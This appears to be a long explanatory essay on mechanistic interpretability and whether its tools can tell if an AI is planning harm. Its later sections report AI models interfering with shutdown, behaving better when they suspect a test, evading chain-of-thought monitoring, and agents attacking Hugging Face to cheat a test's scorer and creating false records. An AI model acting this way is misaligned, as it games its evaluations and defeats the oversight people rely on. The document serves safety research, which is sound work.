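| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **2** |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

Only the correct answer scores 1 for every k. With 113 possible answers, a single value of k would barely separate the correct answer from the best wrong one, which would score 0.998. The network relied mainly on five values of k, which helps because each gives high scores to different wrong answers.

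Nanda and colleagues checked the explanation. They found the waves in the weights, and a formula built from the five values of k accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing those five waves from the calculation ruined performance, while removing all the others improved it.

The network first memorised its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, began to get unseen sums right. By measuring the circuit directly, the researchers could see it growing well before that improvement, which the network's answers alone would not have revealed. By Yudkowsky's argument, people need this kind of advance notice, though here it concerned the ability to add.

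The explanation doesn't always apply to other networks. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some similar networks solve the same problem differently, starting by averaging two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. Nanda and colleagues also had the great advantage of knowing that their network did only one thing.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model does too many things for researchers to list in advance, so they needed a method that could find features they had not specified. The sparse autoencoder, which became the most popular method in 2023 and 2024, is a second, much simpler network. It rewrites the activations from one place in a language model as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

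If x is a list of activations, the autoencoder first calculates a strength fᵢ for every feature, using a matrix followed by a ReLU, so no strength is negative. It then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. Gradient descent adjusts both steps to reduce this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + ...)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the use of features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Longer directions with smaller strengths would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers fix each direction's length or include it in the penalty.

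The three arrows 120° apart in a plane show what the penalty does. When features A and B are both present, the stored point is (0.5, 0.87). One A plus one B gives this point, but so does two As plus two Bs plus one C, because one A, one B and one C add up to zero. The strengths total 2 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the first, which is the correct answer. A real autoencoder has to calculate the strengths in a single step and would only approximate this answer.

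The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. Suppose only A is present, at strength 1, and λ is 0.2. The loss for a reported strength f is then (1 − f)² + 0.2f, which is smallest at f = 0.9. The autoencoder finds the right feature but reports a strength 10% too low. Researchers have since designed autoencoders that reduce this error.

The features come without labels, so a researcher or a language model looks at the passages of text that activate a feature most strongly and guesses what they have in common. A good label should predict where the feature will be active in new text.

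Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They trained three autoencoders on activations from the middle of the model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

One feature in the largest dictionary responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on mentions of the bridge in several languages, including Japanese and Russian, and on photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. To test whether the feature affected the model's output, they fixed its strength at ten times the highest value they had seen. When they asked Claude about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to this version for about a day.

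Steering of this kind is much better evidence than a list of examples, because it shows that changing the direction changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. But a strength of ten times the maximum never occurs in ordinary use, so we learn little from the experiment about what the feature normally contributes to an answer, or whether the model also represents the bridge in other ways.

### What the dictionaries leave out

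Each of Anthropic's three dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. About 65% of that dictionary's features were never active in the sample of text they checked.

The missing part affects the model's performance. For *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. GPT-4 could still write fluently, so much of what the reconstruction lost was presumably what makes it better than older models, which is the subject of Yudkowsky's question on Manifold.

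The choice of dictionary also affects which features researchers find. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. That might be harmless, like a more detailed map showing a city's streets. A more serious problem is that the features also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from a Llama model, changing only the random starting values. In the large dictionaries, only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs. If a network has one true list of features, at least one of those runs missed many of them.

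A feature can also have gaps that don't show up in its best examples. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues describe a feature that seemed to respond to words beginning with S but was not active on "short", because a separate feature for that word also represented its first letter. Training favors this arrangement because the autoencoder's penalty is lower when fewer features are active. Anyone who used the first feature to detect words beginning with S would miss "short" without knowing it.

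Finding readable features in a network may not mean that anyone understands it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, automatic tests rated many of these features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Text has patterns of its own, and some remain even after a network with random weights processes it. So a clear description of a feature needs support from an experiment, such as steering, that tests what the feature does.

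In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried using the dictionaries to detect harmful requests, including kinds of jailbreaks that did not appear in the training examples. They compared this approach with a linear probe, which needs no dictionary. The probe learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each activation, then flags a request if the weighted sum is high enough.

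The probe did almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Detectors built from about twenty of the dictionary's features could fit the familiar examples but did clearly worse on new ones. Training the dictionary on conversations to suit the task better closed only about half of the gap.

The probe could use the information, so it was in the activations, but the dictionary had lost some of it or scattered it. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, has told 80,000 Hours that he is now "a big convert to probes". But a probe needs labelled examples of whatever it is meant to detect, while a dictionary can turn up a feature that nobody thought to look for. A probe can also pick up information that a network contains but never uses.

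### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't show how they combine to produce an answer. Anthropic published two papers on this question in March 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain a method for studying it in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

The method uses a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a transcoder. An autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder learns to predict the output of a feed-forward step from its input, using a small number of active features. Replacing all the feed-forward steps with transcoders gives a substitute model made of parts that people can try to name. The transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku contained 30 million features.

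In tests in *Circuit Tracing*, the substitute chose the same next token as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts. The researchers therefore correct it for each prompt they study. They measure the difference between each layer of the substitute and the original, and add it back as an unexplained "error". They also copy from the original which earlier tokens each attention head attended to. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

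With the attention fixed, the effect of one feature on a later one is the first feature's strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. If the strength is 4 and the weight is 0.5, the first feature contributes 2 to the later feature's input. The researchers calculate all these contributions, discard the small ones and draw the rest as an attribution graph, with arrows from the words of the prompt, through features, to the answer. They then group similar features by hand.

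One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and "capital" activates features that promote the name of a capital. Together these activate features that promote "Austin". A weaker arrow goes straight from Dallas to Austin, so the answer seems to come partly from these steps and partly from a direct association between the two cities.

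To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and inserted features recorded on a prompt about California. The answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model represents the state internally before it outputs the capital.

The graphs also suggest that some features are shared across languages. When the researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same features for smallness and for opposites were active each time, while other features set the language of the answer. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This is some evidence against the idea that a network's contents must be alien, because a feature that responds to smallness in three languages is close to the human concept of smallness.

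Another graph showed how the model added 36 and 59. It used one set of features to estimate the size of the total and another to work out the last digit exactly, then combined them to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the usual school method of adding the columns and carrying the 1, which was not what the graph showed.

These are all cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then they capture only a small part of what the model does. Anthropic estimated that a person needed several hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words.

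These graphs leave out some of the model's computation. Some of it is in the error terms, and some is left out by design, because the researchers copy the attention patterns without explaining them. An induction head works by selecting which earlier tokens to attend to, so the graphs omit the most important step in the first transformer circuit anyone understood. Anthropic later extended the method to cover attention.

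### Splitting up the weights

Everything from the sparse autoencoder onwards deals mainly with activations, which show what an AI is thinking. The reasons it thinks that depend on the weights, the matrices in Yudkowsky's phrase, and are harder to work out, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page of the online supplement to his and Soares's book.

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to write a network's weight matrices as sums of simpler matrices, each of which does one job. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition. In this version, the pieces must add up to the original weights, as few pieces as possible should be needed for any one input, and each piece should be as simple as possible.

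Suppose a network contains this matrix:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose also that the two inputs are always either equal, such as (5, 5), or opposite, such as (5, −5). The matrix is the sum of two simpler matrices. The first has 2 in every position, and the second has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For (5, 5), the first gives the full answer, (20, 20), and the second gives (0, 0). For (5, −5), the first gives (0, 0) and the second gives the full answer, (10, −10).

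No single entry in the original matrix would have revealed this. The 3 is 2 + 1 and the 1 is 2 − 1, so each weight combines the values needed for two jobs. Splitting the matrix into its left and right columns would also give pieces that add up to the original, but this split fails the second condition because every input would need both pieces.

The first version took a lot of computing power, because every piece was as large as the whole network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced the computation in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Each of their pieces belongs to one matrix and consists of two lists of numbers, one for the matrix's rows and one for its columns. Multiplying each row number by each column number gives the piece's value at every position in the matrix. For one of GPT-3's square attention matrices, a piece would take 24,576 numbers instead of 151 million. A second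 network predicts which pieces matter for a given input. To check its predictions, the researchers remove random amounts of the pieces that supposedly don't matter and see whether the output stays the same.

Both papers tested their methods on toy networks for which the researchers already knew the right answer, including versions of the small superposition models that Elhage and colleagues had studied. That is a sensible first test, but those networks are vastly smaller than a commercial language model, and nobody knows the right answer for GPT-3 to check the methods against.

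If the method can be scaled up, it would avoid one weakness of sparse autoencoders, because its pieces have to add up to the original weights, so a third of the network can't be left over as error. But it could still produce thousands of pieces that nobody can name. Weight-sparse training makes the same problem easier, but it can't be used on a model that already exists.

### Words a model is ready to say

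Gurnee and colleagues used another method that works on activations to look inside Anthropic's Claude models for concepts that a model could put into words but had not yet expressed. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) reported a small set of such representations that the models also use for reasoning.

Their tool builds on an older one called the logit lens. The logit lens takes the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores and applies it to a middle layer, skipping the layers in between. This works fairly well near the end of a network, but in earlier layers the same concept may have different coordinates, and the result is often gibberish.

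Gurnee and colleagues correct for the change of coordinates. They nudge the activations at a middle layer, mathematically, and calculate how the final layer would change, both at the current token and at later ones. They average the results over a thousand prompts to get one matrix for each layer:

J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in middle activations)

Multiplying a layer's activations by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words. The tool is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, because J is a type of matrix known as a Jacobian. In a single prompt, a direction might raise the score of "eight" only because the prompt is about spiders. Averaging over a thousand prompts leaves the direction's general tendency to make the model produce a particular word.

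When the model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers replaced the spider direction in the activations with the ant direction, without changing anything else, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The researchers checked whether the spider direction already contained some "eight", in which case the swap might have worked by inserting a "six". They compared swapping the animals with swapping the answers directly, at different depths in the network. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it works out the number of legs.

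On 50 questions like this, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The lens also supported the earlier finding about languages. When the model gave the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the English word "big" appeared in the middle layers. Replacing "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" made the model answer with the Chinese for "long".

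These directions, which the paper calls the J-space, never account for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. To test whether they matter more than that share suggests, the researchers built a representation of each hidden concept without using the lens. They split each representation into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it, then swapped each part separately across 90 questions.

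| What the researchers swapped | Share of the concept's variance | Answer changed as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Part inside the J-space | about 10–15% | 61% |
| The rest | about 85–90% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held fixed | about 85–90% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the rest of the representation affects the answer mostly by altering the J-space in later layers.

Much of the model's work does not depend on the J-space. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently represents the language in more than one way, and the lens shows only the representation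 that the model uses to answer questions.

The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token, across many layers. The model could still answer multiple-choice questions and judge whether a review was positive, but its accuracy on questions that needed a hidden intermediate step fell almost to zero. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

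Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the global workspace, a theory of human consciousness in which a small amount of information becomes available to the whole brain while most processing stays unconscious. They take no position on whether a model has experiences. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic commissioned, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the theory's best-known neural version, call the result a landmark but also list differences from the brain. For example, the brain sustains its workspace with loops of activity, which the model largely lacks. In the same collection, Nanda, who does not work for Anthropic, replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model.

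The lens also has many failures. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced one argument with another in sixteen kinds of question, such as France with China in questions about capitals and currencies, the answer changed correctly in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. In roughly the first third of the network, the lens shows mostly noise, and they can't say whether there is nothing there to read or the lens can't read it. Elsewhere it sometimes produces words that make no sense to them. It also shows which concepts are present but not how they relate, so "dog", "man" and "bites" would not show who bit whom.

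Finally, the basic lens can name only concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", a type of attack on AI systems, appears as two separate words that the reader has to put together. The researchers have begun extending the lens to phrases, but these are still made of human words. If Yudkowsky is right that much of what the matrices encode is alien, the lens is badly suited to finding it.

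It's also unclear whether the workspace would pass Yudkowsky's test on Manifold. The pattern is useful and nobody designed it, but cognitive science knew the idea long before 2006, because the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the global workspace in 1988.

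## Whether these tools can tell if a model is planning harm

Yudkowsky's question for interpretability researchers in item 25 of *AGI Ruin* was "So was it planning how to kill us or not?" Researchers now have several methods that bear on this question, but nobody has a confirmed example of an AI with such a plan, so they have had to test the methods on substitutes. These include goals that researchers deliberately trained into a model and lies that a model told because its instructions encouraged it to.

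Finding a goal that somebody planted shows that a method can work. Finding one that nobody planted is harder, because the investigators don't know what to look for or whether there is anything to find. The hardest task is showing that a model has no harmful goal, which is what a company would most like to know before it releases a powerful system.

### A goal planted on purpose

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a contest called an auditing game. One group, the red team, trained a language model to have a hidden objective, and other teams tried to identify it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the set-up. The objective was to exploit known faults in a reward model, a second network that scores a language model's answers during training. For example, a reward model might give higher scores to answers that ended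 with a proverb, and a language model with this objective would then add proverbs whether or not anyone wanted them. The red team also trained the model not to reveal its objective, so the other teams couldn't simply ask it.

Those teams did not know what the red team had done. Their methods included behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of the training data, and most of the teams found the objective. Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the winning team had a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a combination of features. The team's one member in New York finished before the others, on the Pacific coast, had started work.

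Nanda likes this kind of result because the contest had a right answer. Experienced researchers often disagree about whether an experiment supports an explanation of a network. If a team finds a hidden goal sooner than its rivals, its tools were probably useful, even if the team missed some details.

But the tools were not enough by themselves. Success relied heavily on samples of the training data, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, and the team without them failed. The red team had trained the objective into the model, so the data was a natural place to look for traces of it. A goal that arose by accident might leave no obvious trace there, and an outside inspector might not have access to the data. This was also a single contest, so skill or luck could explain why one team beat another.

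*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the exercise into a repeatable test. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Asking directly does not reveal the behaviour in any of them. An AI agent then investigates each model with whatever tools the researchers give it. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. The agent therefore did best by studying how the model behaved, which does not require understanding its weights.

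How easy a model was to audit also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and training models more effectively not to confess made auditing even harder. Nobody knows which planting technique, if any, produces something like a goal that arises on its own.

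### Probes for deception

Researchers also use linear probes, which flagged harmful requests in Google DeepMind's tests, to look for deception. Such a probe raises an alarm when a weighted sum of the model's activations is above a threshold:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + ...

Here the h's are the activations and the w's are the probe's weights. One of the simplest ways to choose the weights is to average the activations over many deceptive answers and subtract the average over many honest ones. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses this method as a baseline.

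Suppose there are only two activations, which average (3, 1) for deceptive answers and (1, 2) for honest ones. Subtracting the honest average from the deceptive one gives the weights (2, −1). The deceptive average then scores 5 and the honest average scores 0, so a reasonable threshold is 2.5. A new answer with activations (2, 1) scores 3 and is flagged, while one with (2, 2) scores 2 and is not. A real probe does the same with thousands of activations, and it takes little enough computation to run on every answer a model gives.

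In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes to detect deception in general, including deception without a direct lie. To get examples of deception, researchers usually put a model in a fictional situation that encourages it to deceive, such as one where it has something to hide about insider trading.

How much a probe catches depends on how many false alarms its users will accept. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of a Gemini model working as an agent. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. This common measure is the chance that a deceptive example scores higher than an honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. But with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 56.8% of the runs in which the agent had falsified something. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. Even a 2% rate could be a nuisance in practice, since an agent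 would set off an average of one false alarm every 50 innocent turns.

In this experiment, the researchers replayed the records through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to that model's activations rather than Gemini's. This could be a practical way to monitor a system whose weights are secret. But the method shows only that a second model's activations register something false in the record, so it can't show what Gemini was trying to do.

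A probe learns whatever distinguishes its deceptive examples from its honest ones, which may not be honesty. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes, including Goldowsky-Dill's, on questions that separate truth from features that usually accompany it. One test asks a model to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The test then gives the probe two answers: "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which follows the rule but is wrong. A probe that detects falsehood should flag "[11]", while one that has learned to detect disobedience will flag "(13)".

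In another test, earlier examples in the prompt make false answers more likely than true ones. In a third, the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests.

Von Klinski and colleagues also collected 8,916 answers from three models. Half were ordinary truthful answers, and in the other half the model was playing someone who rejects established facts, such as a flat-earther. Many of the probes failed here too, especially when the true and false answers followed the same instructions. Whether this counts as a failure to detect lying is more debatable, because a model that plays a flat-earther on request isn't necessarily trying to fool anyone. The researchers count the role-played answers as lies because they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant and could mislead a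 reader regardless of why the model gave them.

They then trained a new probe on simple facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three tests. So the training examples caused at least some of the problem, and researchers can improve those. But they had to think of the three confusions before they could test for them.

Other research suggests that probes work best on the kinds of deception their trainers expected. In the experiments for *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), many lie detectors failed when a true answer went against what the user expected, but a probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes. Picking the best single probe raised the average AUROC score by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The researchers made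 those choices after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit. Such probes are weakest against the kind of system Yudkowsky worries about, one that deceives its developers in a way they haven't thought of.

Tools for detecting deception are also hard to test. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. They borrow a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its appearance alone, and an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes, which is the kind of deception people fear from AI. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum.

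The usual fictional scenarios have a similar weakness, because a model playing a dishonest character may just be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, so an apparent lie may be an honest mistake. The 56.8% catch rate in *AgentDecept* therefore covers only falsification that a judge could identify from a record. The rate could be much lower for an AI that is carefully deceiving its developers, and there is currently no way to measure it.

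### Models that recognise a test

Researchers have found at least one kind of hidden thought in commercial models that nobody planted there, which is that someone may be testing the model. Much of the evidence comes from system cards, in which companies describe their safety tests of a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from 2025, was the company's first to include results from mechanistic interpretability. According to a passage quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model recognised many of the alignment tests and "would generally behave unusually well" afterwards. This is a mild version of the problem in item 17 of *AGI Ruin*, that good behaviour in training reveals little about what a system will do later.

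A model can mention in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also looked for cases in which the model considered this without mentioning it. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, the model's activations suggested that it was considering whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests.

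Anthropic then suppressed these internal representations to see whether the model would act differently. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, considers this part of the card's most innovative work. Mythos Preview behaved slightly worse under suppression. In Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, suppression increased deception by more than it had in earlier models. Some of the models' good behaviour therefore seems to depend on their suspecting a test, although suppressing part of a network can also disturb other things.

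In May 2026 Anthropic published another way to look for unspoken thoughts, the natural language autoencoder. It uses two trained copies of a model, one that turns activations into a written description and another that tries to reconstruct the activations from it. If the reconstruction is good, the description must contain much of the information in the activations. According to Live in the Future, the method detected unspoken awareness of being tested on 26% of coding benchmark problems, 16% of safety tests involving destructive code, and less than 1% of real conversations.

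The gap between tests and real conversations is good evidence that the descriptions reflect something in the activations. It is weaker evidence that the model "thought" the exact words in a description. A language model wrote the descriptions, and it could have detected signs of a benchmark problem and added a plausible remark about being tested.

These results come closer than the auditing game to finding something unknown, since nobody had trained the models to hide their suspicions. But researchers already knew roughly what to look for, because models had been mentioning tests in their text. Recognising a test is also very different from planning to harm anyone. The findings show that researchers can sometimes find a relevant thought in a model's activations when its text leaves that thought out.

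### Reading the chain of thought

Most reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and investigators can read this chain of thought without special tools. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people had been scared of black boxes that would do inscrutable things, "and they just think in English?" He called this extraordinarily convenient.

One of his examples began with a demonstration by Palisade Research, an AI safety group. Its researchers gave models ten easy maths problems and told them partway through that they would be shut down after the next problem. Some models interfered with the shutdown, even when instructed to allow it. This looked like the drive for self-preservation that Yudkowsky has predicted for decades.

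Sen Rajamanoharan, a researcher on Nanda's team, read the chain of thought of a model in this situation and found a more mundane explanation. The model had been told to solve ten problems and reasoned that it couldn't if it was shut down. Because the written reasoning alone could have been misleading, he tested this explanation by changing the instructions to make clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. The interference stopped completely. Together, the chain of thought and the experiment gave a fairly convincing answer about what the model was trying to do, and nobody had to interpret its weights.

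Nanda compares the chain of thought to a notepad. Someone multiplying two four-digit numbers will probably need the notepad, and what they write will show roughly how they did it. If they are asked for six times five, they already know the answer and could write anything. A chain of thought is likewise most revealing when a model needs it to do the task. Nanda thinks current models would probably need one to scheme against developers or sabotage their code, because those tasks are hard enough.

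On easier questions, the chain of thought can leave out the real reason for an answer. In research that Nanda contributed to, models sometimes contradicted themselves when researchers swapped the order of two things in a comparison. The models gave plausible reasons for both answers and never mentioned the order.

In 2025 he guessed that the chain of thought would stay valuable for another one to three years. Models might become able to plan without writing anything down. Training might also compress the text into a shorthand that people can't follow, since every word takes computing time. Or developers might let models reason in lists of numbers, which hold more information than words. Investigators would then need interpretability tools to read any of the reasoning.

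By September 2026 the method had become less reliable in one leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's "monitorability has decreased" compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Gizmodo quotes the full system card as calling the decrease "substantial". When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, though OpenAI said these were mostly tests in which it had told the model to do so. The company also reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions overall, and that it saw no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. Still, OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model's alignment that go beyond its chain of thought.

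Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times and so can do more work between written words. The safety experts Fortune spoke to feared that other companies would take the idea further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps. They were not necessarily worried that the design had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

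### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Afterwards, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out, among other things, why the agents had done it. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

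The investigators relied mainly on two sources of evidence, both text. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each with an agent's actions and unedited chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. To study motives, the investigators took 100 agents that had joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined, and had AI systems classify the reasons in those agents' transcripts, allowing more than one reason per agent.

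Of the 100, 97 seemed to want information about the program that would score their test, or access to it. 89 seemed to want solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 seemed to want to help other agents. Understanding the scoring program appeared to be the main reason for about 60. In a smaller set of transcripts, the investigators found that agents often said in their reasoning that they were doing something unintended.

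In this case, the investigators could tentatively answer a question much like Yudkowsky's. The agents appear to have been trying to cheat on a test, and the published analysis does not list a wish to hurt people among their motives. The investigators found that the agents often reasoned about avoiding automated security checks, but found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive humans.

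The investigators acknowledged that this could be wrong in several ways. The transcripts were so long that GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that had itself produced about 5% of the agents in the attack, had to do most of the reading. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators didn't notice it lying, but they doubted they would have caught it. They also had no time to check the classification of motives in detail. More than 7% of the transcripts contained some false records that agents had created, though these were all small and easy to spot.

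They could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. So they could not run an experiment like Rajamanoharan's, which changed the instructions to test whether the stated reason was the real one. The inquiry also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It took place after the attack, whereas Yudkowsky wants an answer before anyone runs a system that could kill everyone.

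### Ruling a plan out

A clean result from a detector is reassuring only if the detector would probably have caught a real plan. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new system is deceiving them, and a detector that never gives false alarms finds nothing. If the detector catches 57% of deceptive systems, the chance falls to about 4.6%. If it catches only 10%, the chance is still about 9.1%. Developers can measure the catch rate on planted goals and role-played lies, but not yet on strategic deception, if Smith and colleagues are right, so they wouldn't know which figure to believe.

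Nanda's essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* discusses how hard it is to prove that a model isn't deceptive. He doesn't expect any other method to guarantee this either, and compares it to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you.

Developers can try to show that a system is safe without showing what its goals are. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses two such arguments. The inability argument is that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The control argument is that the developers' safeguards would stop it. Developers can support both by testing what the system can do, without reading its goals from the weights.

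As AI systems improve, it becomes harder to argue that they are unable to cause harm. OpenAI reports that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Developers have to rely more on control for a model like that. OpenAI's safeguards include monitors that read the model's chain of thought.

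## How interpretability researchers have answered the charge

Few interpretability researchers respond to the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices" itself. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* does, though much of it compares matrices with other designs. Neel Nanda used a similar phrase in a 2025 interview with Wiblin. He wanted to correct people who think of networks as "inscrutable sequences of matrices" that nobody can trust without interpreting them, and who expect to trust them once they have been interpreted. He didn't dispute the description, but he objected that no kind of safety research, including interpretability, will provide that much confidence.

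Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts the description but words it differently. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he writes that people who look inside a modern AI system see "vast matrices of billions of numbers" and can't easily tell how these work. He calls this ignorance essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Some of the problems he lists are unrelated to AI turning on its makers. Lenders, for instance, can't use such models to assess mortgages where the law requires them to explain their decisions.

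These researchers disagree with Yudkowsky, and with one another, mainly about how much people can learn to read and how soon.

### Whether anyone can understand a whole network

Chris Olah agrees with Yudkowsky that nobody designs what is inside a network. "We don't make them, we grow them," he said in a 2024 interview, which appears at the end of the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He compared the architecture to a scaffold and the training objective to a light that the circuits grow towards. But he thinks networks, like living things, have an anatomy that can be studied.

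Olah's main evidence is that the same parts appear in different neural networks and in animal brains. Image models consistently contain neurons that detect curves, and so do monkey brains. Researchers found neurons that detect boundaries between coarse and fine detail in artificial networks before they found them in rodents. Olah's explanation, which he calls wild speculation, is that ideas such as a line or a dog are the most efficient way to describe the world, so different systems converge on them.

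If he is right, networks should be less alien than Yudkowsky expects. But the evidence from non-vision networks is mixed. Similar networks can learn different ways to do modular addition, and a paper Nanda worked on about whether networks converge on the same solutions needed two follow-up papers to correct its errors. Nanda told Wiblin he thinks he believes the third paper, but isn't entirely sure.

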